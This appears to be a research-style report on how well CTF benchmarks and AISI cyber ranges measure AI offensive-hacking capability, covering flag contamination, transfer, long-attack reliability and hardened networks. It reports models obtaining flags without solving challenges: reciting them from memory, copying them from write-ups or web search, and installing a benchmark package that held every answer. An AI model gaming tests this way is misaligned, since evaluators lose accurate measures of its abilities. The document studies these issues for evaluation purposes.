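The second row arguably belongs with the first, because a model that deciphers a message in its reasoning, without running any code, has still done what the challenge required. If the two rows are combined, about 84% of the flags reflect real work on the problem. Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as recalled and looked-up ones, so careless challenge design inflated these scores more than memorised flags did.

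The judges had no reference solutions, so they had to infer which step was the attack. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the judgements that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of those that no attack had taken place, so the shortcut figure is the less reliable of the two. Milner and colleagues concede that even a human can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on trivial challenges.

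The two case studies illustrate the rarer ways of getting a flag without solving the challenge. In an InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from its reasoning. In a Cybench web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it took the flag from the organisers' public write-up. An honest solve was impossible in both cases. These runs show how easily a broken test can go unnoticed when a model returns the correct flag, but they don't show what the models would have done with a working test.

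The share of flags with neither an executed attack nor a confirmed derivation behind them ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. The $3 cap probably explains part of the high figure for Cybench, which many risk assessments use. A long attack runs out of money under a tight cap, while an agent that happens upon an exposed flag spends little. The typical model recovered a flag on 36% of Cybench tasks, whereas the best systems in *CT0* solved more than 80% with up to $40 per challenge. Unsupported flags came from roughly 11% of all attempts on Cybench and 7% on CTFTiny, a much smaller gap than among successful attempts.

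Removing the faulty challenges would not solve the problem, because only five exposed their flag to all six models. On 40% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, some models executed an attack and others got the flag without one. Filtering by keyword doesn't work either. Milner and colleagues searched for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed each flag, and the search picked out 28.2% of the flags obtained through an attack and 29.0% of those obtained without one.

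They also rescored the models, counting only executed attacks. Every model lost between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points (the paper prints a plain per cent sign, but its totals fit only percentage points). The rank correlation between the old and new scores, which would be 1 if the models kept the same order, was 0.60 overall and about zero on Hack The Box. Models with similar scores change places easily, so these correlations are weak evidence about which model is better. The size of the drop depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. An evaluator could therefore estimate a correction for each benchmark and apply it to any similar model, without claiming that one developer's model cheats more than another's.

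### Remembering how, rather than what

Someone reading a trace can spot a model that recites a flag, but not one that remembers how a published solution works and carries it out, because the trace then shows a real attack. All four benchmarks are public, so most of the 770 executed attacks could in principle be of this kind.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how much published write-ups help models solve challenges. Models attempted 658 challenges from a public archive, first without help and then, where a write-up was available, with the write-up in the prompt and the flag removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, although only 150 of the challenges had a matching write-up. If the whole gain came from those, the write-ups helped it solve about 67 more of the 150, a very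 large effect. A model that partly remembers a write-up from training presumably benefits less than one that has it in the prompt.

The obvious remedy is to use challenges that have no write-ups yet. For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live competitions during 2025. They forwarded only the first correct answer to each challenge to the organisers, so that the agents appeared as one team and barely affected the contest. For comparison, they used 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which draws on competitions from 2017 to 2023. Three models, each with two scaffolds and up to three attempts, solved 14.4% of the older tasks and 6.3% of the live ones.

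Recall may explain much of this gap, but the new tasks may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues judged the two sets broadly comparable based on ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, though they admit that these ratings are coarse. Zhuo and colleagues give reason to doubt the match, because they describe NYU CTF Bench as university-level but class SekaiCTF, one of the five live events, as professional. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but this is only weak evidence that old benchmarks can be used to rank models, since the orders would match by chance one time in six.

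Lee and colleagues tried to isolate recall by telling the agent not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge. Its success rate on the old benchmark fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). This is weak evidence about recall because a model can't forget on request, and the instruction may also have reduced its use of ordinary security knowledge.

Looking up solutions had a clearer effect. When the researchers gave one of the agents a web search tool, its success rate on the old benchmark nearly doubled, from 12.6% to 24.1%, or about 62 extra solves. The logs showed 71 instances of cheating, 63 of which were copied flags, so copying could account for the entire gain. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every answer. Evaluators learn very little from old challenges when agents can search the web, but banning search makes the test less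 realistic because human competitors use it too.

Another option is to keep the tasks private, as Irregular says it does with its Atomic Tasks, which each test a basic skill such as analysing a cipher or exploiting a faulty program. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored close to zero on the hardest tier until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn. If the tasks are as private as the company says, published solutions can't explain the jump. The best public Cybench scores also rose steeply in the second half of 2025, reaching 82% in November, so better recall of Cybench probably doesn't fully explain that rise.

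The 60% is an average over the leading models at the time, so it isn't any single model's score. Irregular also changed its scaffolds between measurements, and it attributes the improvement to a mixture of better reasoning, training data and tools. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks to check how new or difficult they are. "Atomic" is also a loose description of the hardest tier, where a model has to chain several vulnerabilities.

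New challenges can still resemble old ones. In Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues' *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), the best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on ten realistic challenges. The models did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required unusual discoveries or adapting over a long attack. This is consistent with models relying on familiar patterns, but the unusual challenges may simply have been harder for everyone.

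### Changing the code but not the problem

Comparing two sets of challenges always mixes the effects of novelty and difficulty. Rewriting a challenge avoids some of this problem, because the new version can be compared with the original. *AgentLSD* (2026), which uses CTFs to study how agents respond to deceptive content, points out that a researcher can change one thing while keeping the vulnerability, solution and flag the same.

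In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a program that rewrites Python challenges in this way. They started with 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench, and made 23 new versions of each. The original attack method works on every version. They then ran nine models, some at more than one reasoning setting, five times on each version. The table shows some of the results, each based on 1,040 attempts.

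| Version | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| All of these, and renamed | 55.7% |
| Scrambled by a code-obfuscation program | 28.4% |

These results make it unlikely that the models relied on memorised flags. If the rewritten challenges kept their original flags, a model that knew a flag could have submitted it however scrambled the code was, and the success rate would not have fallen to 28%. If the challenges had new flags, a memorised one would have been wrong on the renamed versions, where the models still succeeded 97% of the time. Memorised methods are harder to rule out, because the same method solves every version of a challenge.

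The fall from 98% to 64% may not reflect a loss of skill, because the models ran out of their 200,000 tokens in 97.9% of the failures and very rarely gave wrong answers. On the versions with everything added, they made about twice as many tool calls as on the originals, mostly to search through the clutter for the few lines that mattered. Honarvar and colleagues did not test larger budgets, but given how much AISI's results improved with more tokens, some of these failures would probably have become successes.

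The obfuscated versions were harder than the average solve rate suggests, because three of the 16 challenges only require running a file, which obfuscation doesn't affect. If the models always solved those three, they solved only about 12% of the other obfuscated challenges.

The study also provides little evidence about difficult problems. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose challenges that models could already solve, and some need only a one-line change to the code. None of the pilot's three restricted-environment challenges was among them. So the evidence that models can handle superficial changes comes from easy tasks, and it is still unknown whether they can do the same on a challenge like Frog WAF.

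### Teaching a model one thing and testing it on another

The studies so far test whether a model that has solved one challenge can solve another version of it. Training experiments test transfer more directly. Researchers train an existing model further on one set of tasks and measure how its performance changes on a different set.

Zhuo and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 486 records of stronger models solving CTFs. They tested the results on three benchmarks, after removing three training challenges that also appeared there. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), improved on all three:

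| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% |

The model's average over all the tasks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, and the two smaller versions gained 5.6 points each. Training on a few hundred solutions evidently helps with challenges the model has not seen. But the training set covered the same six categories as the benchmarks, from cryptography to web security, so the experiment does not show whether practice in one category helps with another.

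Narrower training has given mixed results. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to find flags hidden with obscure features of Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux. On unfamiliar tasks of the same type, its success rate rose from 11.6% to 43.6%. On InterCode-CTF, the trained model solved 32 of 100 tasks. According to the abstract, the training changed which of these tasks the model solved, with a gain of 33 points in forensics. A gain that large without a comparable rise overall implies losses in other categories. Zhuo and colleagues had measured the same model at 41.8% on InterCode-CTF without extra training, but they used a different scaffold and slightly fewer tasks, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, these results don't suggest that the narrow training made the model better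 at hacking in general.

*CyberForge* (2026) found broader transfer. It trained open models on vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, then tested them on 230 tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, a 12-billion-parameter model improved from 3.9% to 12.8% on the unfamiliar languages by the stricter measure, and from 8.7% to 16.7% on the familiar ones. The gains were similar, so what the model learned about vulnerabilities, or about working through a large program, was evidently not specific to C and C++.

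It is less clear what these models are learning. In the experiment by Muzsai and colleagues, a small model trained only on easy cryptography challenges also improved on picoCTF, a collection that includes web, forensics and other problems. During training, the share of its code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. Its use of the required answer format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps. Both improvements would help on any benchmark with a similar set-up, whether or not the model understood security any better. The share of challenges it solved rose more slowly, from 10% to 30%, so the model did learn more than how to write working code and format its answers.

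Experiments outside security strengthen this doubt. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), training on general agent tasks improved software-engineering scores, even though the training data contained no software engineering. That result comes from a single training run without confidence intervals. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) compared training on mathematics, software engineering and general material, and each kind of training carried over to other domains to some degree. If almost any practice at using a computer makes a model a better agent, a rise in CTF scores after CTF training doesn't show that the skill that transferred was hacking.

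Researchers could help settle this by training one copy of a model on CTFs and another on an equal amount of ordinary programming work, then comparing them on unfamiliar security tasks. They would also need to check the training examples. Milner and colleagues point out that a flag is the only proof that CTF-Dojo's examples are genuine solutions, so a model trained on them may learn shortcuts along with skills.

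### When scores rise together

People base most of their beliefs about general hacking skill on comparing models rather than training them. A model that does well on one security benchmark usually does well on the others. Zhuo and colleagues report scores on three benchmarks for twelve models that they had not given extra training. The rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, calculated from those scores, range from 0.83 to 0.96.

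The pattern also holds across types of challenge. CTF-Dojo reports results for six models on its own tasks in six categories. In every category, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 came last or tied for last. Models seem to differ along something like a single scale of ability.

Yet the same figures show that one model's success rate can vary widely between types of challenge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 61.9% of the web challenges but only 14.7% of those that involve exploiting a faulty program, even though that was the best result of the six models. The order of two models can also reverse from one benchmark to another. DeepSeek-V3 solved more of Cybench than Gemini 2.5 Flash did (27.5% against 17.5%) but less than half as much of NYU CTF Bench (6.2% against 14.1%).

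A correlation across models mainly reflects how the models differ from one another. Newer and larger models have usually had more training of every kind, so their scores tend to rise together even if the skills have little to do with each other, just as shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Size is only a crude measure of general ability, and its effect is uneven within the Qwen3 family. Across the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the InterCode-CTF score rises steadily from 41.8% to 65.9%, but on Cybench the 14-billion model solves five tasks and the other two solve two each.

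Specialised training could show whether security skill can improve independently of general ability, but the available evidence is too mixed to settle the question. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes gains on both security tests and general question answering after further training of a security model. The training material included mathematics and instruction-following as well as security, so it is impossible to tell which part produced which gain.

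The correlation is still useful for predicting what an untested model can do. If a developer releases a new general-purpose model with a high score on one CTF benchmark, it will probably score well on another. The expert who expected a solver of Frog WAF to reason well elsewhere made much the same prediction, which is sensible for a general-purpose model. The prediction is much less reliable for a model trained intensively on the type of challenge in the test. The Unix training nearly quadrupled a model's success on the tasks it practised but, as far as the published figures show, mostly raised some results and lowered others on the rest. An evaluator who sees a high score on restricted-environment challenges therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on them.

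## Does success on single challenges predict success on long attacks?

A model's score on single challenges predicts fairly well how far it will get in a long attack compared with other models, but it is a poor predictor of how often the model will finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level CTFs 73% of the time, but it completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, in only three of ten runs.

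### What a sequence adds

In a CTF, the solver knows which server to attack and that it has a weakness, and the flag confirms success at once. An attacker inside a company network has to choose which machines are worth attacking and keep working toward a goal for hours. Mistakes also do more damage there, because an attacker who misreads a result at step five may base the next ten steps on it, while a wrong guess in a CTF wastes a few minutes.

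In 2025 AI agents still handled these demands badly. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest that April in which teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges. They matched the 403 human teams on these but fell far behind on the multi-step challenges at the end. The figures come from Hack The Box, which ran the contest. The later challenges were probably harder in other ways too, so the contest gives only a rough idea of how much the extra steps mattered.

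AISI found that until late 2025, many models soon stopped making progress in long runs however large their budget, because they lost track of what they had found, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. AISI's scaffold helped by including a compaction tool, which let agents keep track of more of a run's history than would fit in the text a model can consider at once. AISI can't say exactly how much the tool contributed, but older models gained less from extra budget with the same type of scaffold, so the models themselves must have improved too.

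### Choosing among forty targets

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents choose targets. The study put 40 vulnerable web services on one machine, and the agents were told nothing about them. They had to find the services by scanning and work out which had weaknesses they could exploit, with a fixed budget for each service. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the six models, with correct flags from 11 services (27.5%). DeepSeek V4 Pro got eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got seven each, and the other two got five each.

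The models may have scored low for reasons other than having to choose targets. The services came from existing competitions, including Google's, and the models might have failed many of them even when given one at a time. To find out, an evaluator would have to give each model the same 40 services separately, with the same budget for each.

The scaffold also made many of the choices. After the first scan, it queued every service and sent a team of agents to each in turn, and four of the six models worked through all 40. The main decision left to the models was when to give up. The services were unrelated, so a password from one would not open another. CTFExplorer therefore tests breadth but very little of the chaining that a real intrusion requires.

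### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones tests whether a model can chain together the steps of a long attack. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to a full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints along a largely sequential path, so an agent that gets stuck usually can't skip ahead. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens.

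In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the range with industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI was right to conclude little about industrial attacks from the earlier version's failure. It also notes that a large jump in capability can happen without a new model release, so a published evaluation may already be out of date for the version that customers use.

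Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, based on AISI's first announcement, but AISI's May post gives three of ten. The May figure is preferable because it is later and comes directly from AISI, although the post doesn't explain the change. The difference matters very little because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

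By July the best models were close to the end of the range. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed one run in ten.

### Do the same models lead on both tests?

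If single-challenge scores predicted long attacks well, two models with equal CTF scores would get about equally far on a range. AISI made this comparison for two models whose parameters anyone can download. Its results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Open model | Closest match on single tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with the older Claude Opus 4.5 |
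| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both open models did worse on the range than their single-task scores suggested. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels in AISI's single tasks, from beginner to expert. On the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 still matched Opus 4.6 on the single tasks when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, so the lower limit on those tasks doesn't explain the difference.

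One possible reason is that short security tasks give quick, clear feedback, so developers can train a model on them more easily than on attacks that take many hours. AISI doesn't test this explanation. It regards the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

AISI adds that a stall doesn't show what the model lacked. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill to attack the next machine, or it may have had the skill but lost track of the attack during a long run. An evaluator could test this by starting a fresh run at the step where the model got stuck, with all the passwords and notes it should have had by then. If the model then succeeds, the length of the attack was the problem.

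Models that do well on one kind of test still generally do well on the other. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of earlier models on both. The order between those two is less clear. Axios reports that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some CTFs, but GPT-5.5 completed the range no more often.

### How reliable does each step have to be?

Completion rates are low despite high single-task scores partly because an agent must succeed at every step to complete the range. Suppose the agent succeeds at each of the 32 steps with probability p, after any retries, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. Its chance of completing the range is then p^32. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete 19% of runs, and one that succeeds at 98% would complete 52%.

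The same formula converts a completion rate into a success rate per step. Completing three runs in ten implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and completing six in ten implies about 98.4%. On these assumptions, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview doubled its completion rate by cutting its failure rate per step from about 3.7% to 1.6%. A model can therefore go from almost always failing at a long attack to usually succeeding while its scores on single steps change little.

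A CTF score is the wrong per-step success rate for this formula, because most of the 32 steps must be far easier than an expert-level CTF. At 73% per step, the chance of completing all 32 would be about one in 24,000, but Mythos Preview's success rate was three in ten. That is close to the 28% chance of completing four steps at 73% each, so the whole range was about as hard for the model as four expert-level CTFs in a row.

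#### Testing the assumption

The assumption of equal and independent steps also predicts how far an average run gets. The agent completes step k only if it has succeeded k times in a row, which has probability p^k. Adding these probabilities for all 32 steps gives the expected number of completed steps:

p + p^2 + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p)

For p = 96.3%, the predicted average is about 18 steps, counting a finished run as 32. Mythos Preview averaged 22, but with only ten runs, an average could easily be off by four steps by chance, so this gap alone proves little. The calculation can also be reversed to find how many runs a model should have finished given its average, and AISI and CAISI have published averages for two other models.

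| Model | Average steps | Completions predicted in ten runs | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

All three models completed the attack less often than their averages would predict if every step were equally risky. They completed it four times in total, compared with a predicted total of about nine, and their failures came later in the attack than predicted.

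The most likely reason is that some of the later steps are much harder than the rest. As an extreme example, an agent that got past step 18 only 30% of the time but always succeeded at the other 31 steps would complete three runs in ten and average 21.5 steps, almost exactly what Mythos Preview did. Links between steps can't explain the pattern by themselves, because if runs that started well tended to continue well, there would be more complete runs for a given average, not fewer. The token limit may also have contributed, since it stops runs late.

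If the agent has a small chance of failing at every step, it needs to become more reliable at all of them, but if it has one bottleneck, a single new technique or half an hour of human help could take it from three completions in ten to nearly ten. The figure of about 96% per step is therefore a useful summary of how demanding a long attack is, but it doesn't describe the model's actual chance of success at any particular step.

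### Credit for part of an attack

Counting steps gives partial credit, so it showed progress that completion rates did not show. Before April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones. A pass-or-fail score would have rated Claude Opus 4.6, which typically got halfway, the same as a model that never got beyond the first machine.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues built their benchmark, DeepRed, around the same idea. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so a pass-or-fail score would have given them almost no information. They divided a published solution to each challenge into milestones, such as recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. A language model condenses the log of each run, and a judge model marks which milestones the agent reached. The researchers checked these results against those of human raters.

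The best model's 35% on DeepRed is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The milestones also count equally, so an agent gets as much credit for identifying a service as for taking control of the machine, and a score of 35% could consist mostly of reconnaissance. Scoring by milestones suits DeepRed because each challenge has a single solution path. On a network with several ways in, an agent that took an unexpected route would lose credit for its progress.

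Partial credit is also hard to translate into harm. An intruder who stops at step 22 may already have the company's customer records, or may have nothing of value. AISI marks the important milestones on its charts of The Last Ones, and which of these a model reached is a better guide to danger than its average number of steps.

### How token budgets change the answer

The point at which evaluators stop a run affects results on long attacks more than on short challenges. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled human would take, across 78 of its own CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and may account for part of any gap between CTF scores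 and range results.

This helps explain why no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even 100 million may be too few, since Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. But extra tokens have diminishing returns. On AISI's single tasks, each doubling of the tokens raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

An attacker can spend a large budget on one long run or several shorter ones. For single challenges, fresh attempts are often a good use of money, because a new start may avoid a bad idea. On a range, each new attempt has to repeat the earlier steps, which favours one long run until the agent can no longer recover from its mistakes and further tokens are wasted. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult challenges first falls as the budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have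 already gone wrong.

A full run of 100 million tokens is cheap compared with a human expert's time. AISI puts it at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would help a lot if DeepSeek V4-Pro fails at random, but hardly at all if it always stalls at the same step.

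### Cyber time horizons

Instead of testing single challenges and long attacks separately, researchers can put tasks of all lengths on one scale by estimating a model's time horizon. METR developed the method for software tasks, and Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, explains the statistics behind it. They come from exam design, where the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

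P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

The number a describes how sharply success falls as questions get harder. METR used the time a skilled human needs, normally on a logarithmic scale, as the measure of difficulty. Researchers run a model on many tasks, fit this curve to its successes and failures, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is where β equals θ. For an 80% success rate, β must be 1.39/a lower, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

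#### What the trends rest on

Peters found that the 50% horizon for offensive cybersecurity had doubled about every five months since 2019 and had reached six minutes by mid-2025. Peters calls the study a rough research note, and it has major weaknesses. Nearly two-thirds of the 552 tasks involve writing or completing short terminal commands, which requires little hacking skill. Only the 40 Cybench tasks had human completion times from real contests, and Peters estimated most of the other times with help from AI. Peters also assumed that the two oldest models would score zero on every CTF, so the early part of the trend depends entirely on the short commands.

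AISI's version is more careful. It uses human experts' measured completion times for over a third of its tasks and expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above this trend. METR's data on software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

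These figures depend heavily on the token limit. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when AISI raised the limit to 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

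The suite also has few tasks left that are hard for the newest models. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

#### From long puzzles to operations

AISI fits its trend only to single tasks because two ranges were too few to include. The trend therefore describes how quickly models are improving at longer single tasks, and there is good reason to doubt that it predicts success in a long operation.

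Mythos Preview always solves puzzles that take humans eight to 12 hours, but it completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour range, in only three of ten runs, and a newer version completed it in six of ten. Either the model's reliability falls very steeply just beyond the longest puzzle in the suite, or 20 hours of a network attack are harder for a model than a 20-hour puzzle. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how reliability changes at greater lengths, so it can't rule out the steep fall. But human hours measure different things in the two tests. The range's 20 hours are spread over 32 steps, an average of 38 minutes each, so a model has to do many short pieces of work in the right order and keep track of everything important between them, whereas a 12-hour CTF requires one deep piece of work.

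Models have nevertheless improved quickly on ranges. The best average on The Last Ones rose from 16 steps for a model released in February 2026 to 28.5 in July, and two later OpenAI models solved the harder Zero Energy range in every completed run, as Help Net Security reported. Models improved quickly on both long puzzles and long simulated attacks, although the doubling time for one can't be applied to the other.

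Feedback will partly determine whether the same is true of real operations. AISI finds that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, and suspects that it helps less when feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. On a range without defenders, the agent learns almost at once whether a password works and can try again without penalty. In a real attack, a wrong password may set off an alarm that the intruder doesn't learn about for days.

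## Do the results hold on hardened, defended and real systems?

In a test published in October 2025, none of the seven models got past a modern firewall. In December 2026, AISI reported that two newer models had taken over a hardened company network in every run they completed. In tests, then, strong security settings and automated protection no longer reliably stop the best models. There is much less evidence about networks where people detect and respond to attacks.

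A working company's network differs from a test server in several ways. Nobody has planted a weakness in it, and it may be securely configured. Its machines run security software, and staff may be watching the alerts. It also has real users, cloud accounts and forgotten old equipment. Researchers have reproduced only a few of these conditions in any one test.

### Firewalls in 2025

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real, publicly listed vulnerabilities in four increasingly difficult settings. In 17 tasks, the agent faced one vulnerable machine. In seven, it faced several machines and had to work out which were vulnerable. In five, it had to take over one machine and use it to reach the next. In the last three, a web application firewall protected the vulnerable program.

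PACEbench's firewalls were the latest stable versions of widely used open-source products. They had no publicly known vulnerabilities, so the agent had to discover a new way through. It had no guarantee that one existed, whereas anyone who attempts Frog WAF, the hardest challenge in SaferAI's pilot, knows that it can be solved.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score. It solved 41% of the single-machine tasks, and scored about 26% when it had to choose among machines and 27% on the chained attacks. Every model scored zero against the firewalls, although each had five attempts per task.

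Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not yet pose a general threat. Even in 2025, the zeros were weaker evidence than they look. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5. The three open models solved at most 12% of the unprotected single-machine tasks, so we can learn almost nothing about the firewalls from their failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 10 of the 17 unprotected tasks, and at that rate it would fail three similar tasks in a row about one time in five even without a firewall. Running the same three programs with the firewalls switched off would isolate the firewalls' effect.

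The stage with several machines gives a cleaner comparison. Several models could exploit a particular vulnerability when it was on the only machine in the task, but none succeeded when it was on one of a group of machines. The change in surroundings alone was enough to make models with the necessary skill fail.

No one monitored the firewalls in the tasks that Liu and colleagues call "defended", so the scores measure performance against hardened systems. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

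### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models found their own routes.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's summary of AISI's technical report, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Each has its own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions on a Windows network. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection software looks for attacks on individual machines.

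SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

The models started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but without a login to the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. To prove they had done so, they had to submit the password hash of the built-in administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, which an attacker on a Windows network can often use in place of the password itself. AISI gave the models no hints and no internet access.

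| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allows on The Last Ones.

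Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 74%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails. It is still a big change from April, when the best model finished the easier Last Ones in three of ten runs. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report on AISI's announcement, says the institute admitted that progress in 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

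The models' methods also suggest that they did not rely on recall alone. AISI's technical report describes both Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. They drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals, and AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. The network's designers had no solution in mind, so there was no published one to recall. The models may well have known many of the individual techniques from training, but they had to work out how to apply them to this network.

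### How much do the caveats weaken the result?

AISI devotes much of its report to the test's limits. Some greatly affect what the result means, but others matter less than they first appear to.

#### A head start inside the network

The misconfigured router let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise".

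Professional testers often choose such a position deliberately, because one employee who opens the wrong attachment can give an attacker the same foothold. The result is therefore still relevant to real attacks despite the error, but it provides no evidence that the models could have got in.

The builders' error also complicates the claim that the network was hardened, because nobody knows whether the models would have found another route without it. But real networks contain such mistakes too, and finding them is a large part of an attacker's work. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models starting both outside and inside the network. If the success rate from outside is much lower, the router was important to the December result.

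#### Missing protection and older patches

AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a set of Windows protections, because it did not work well on the range's simulated machines. The set includes Credential Guard, which makes it harder for an intruder to steal login details from a machine's memory.

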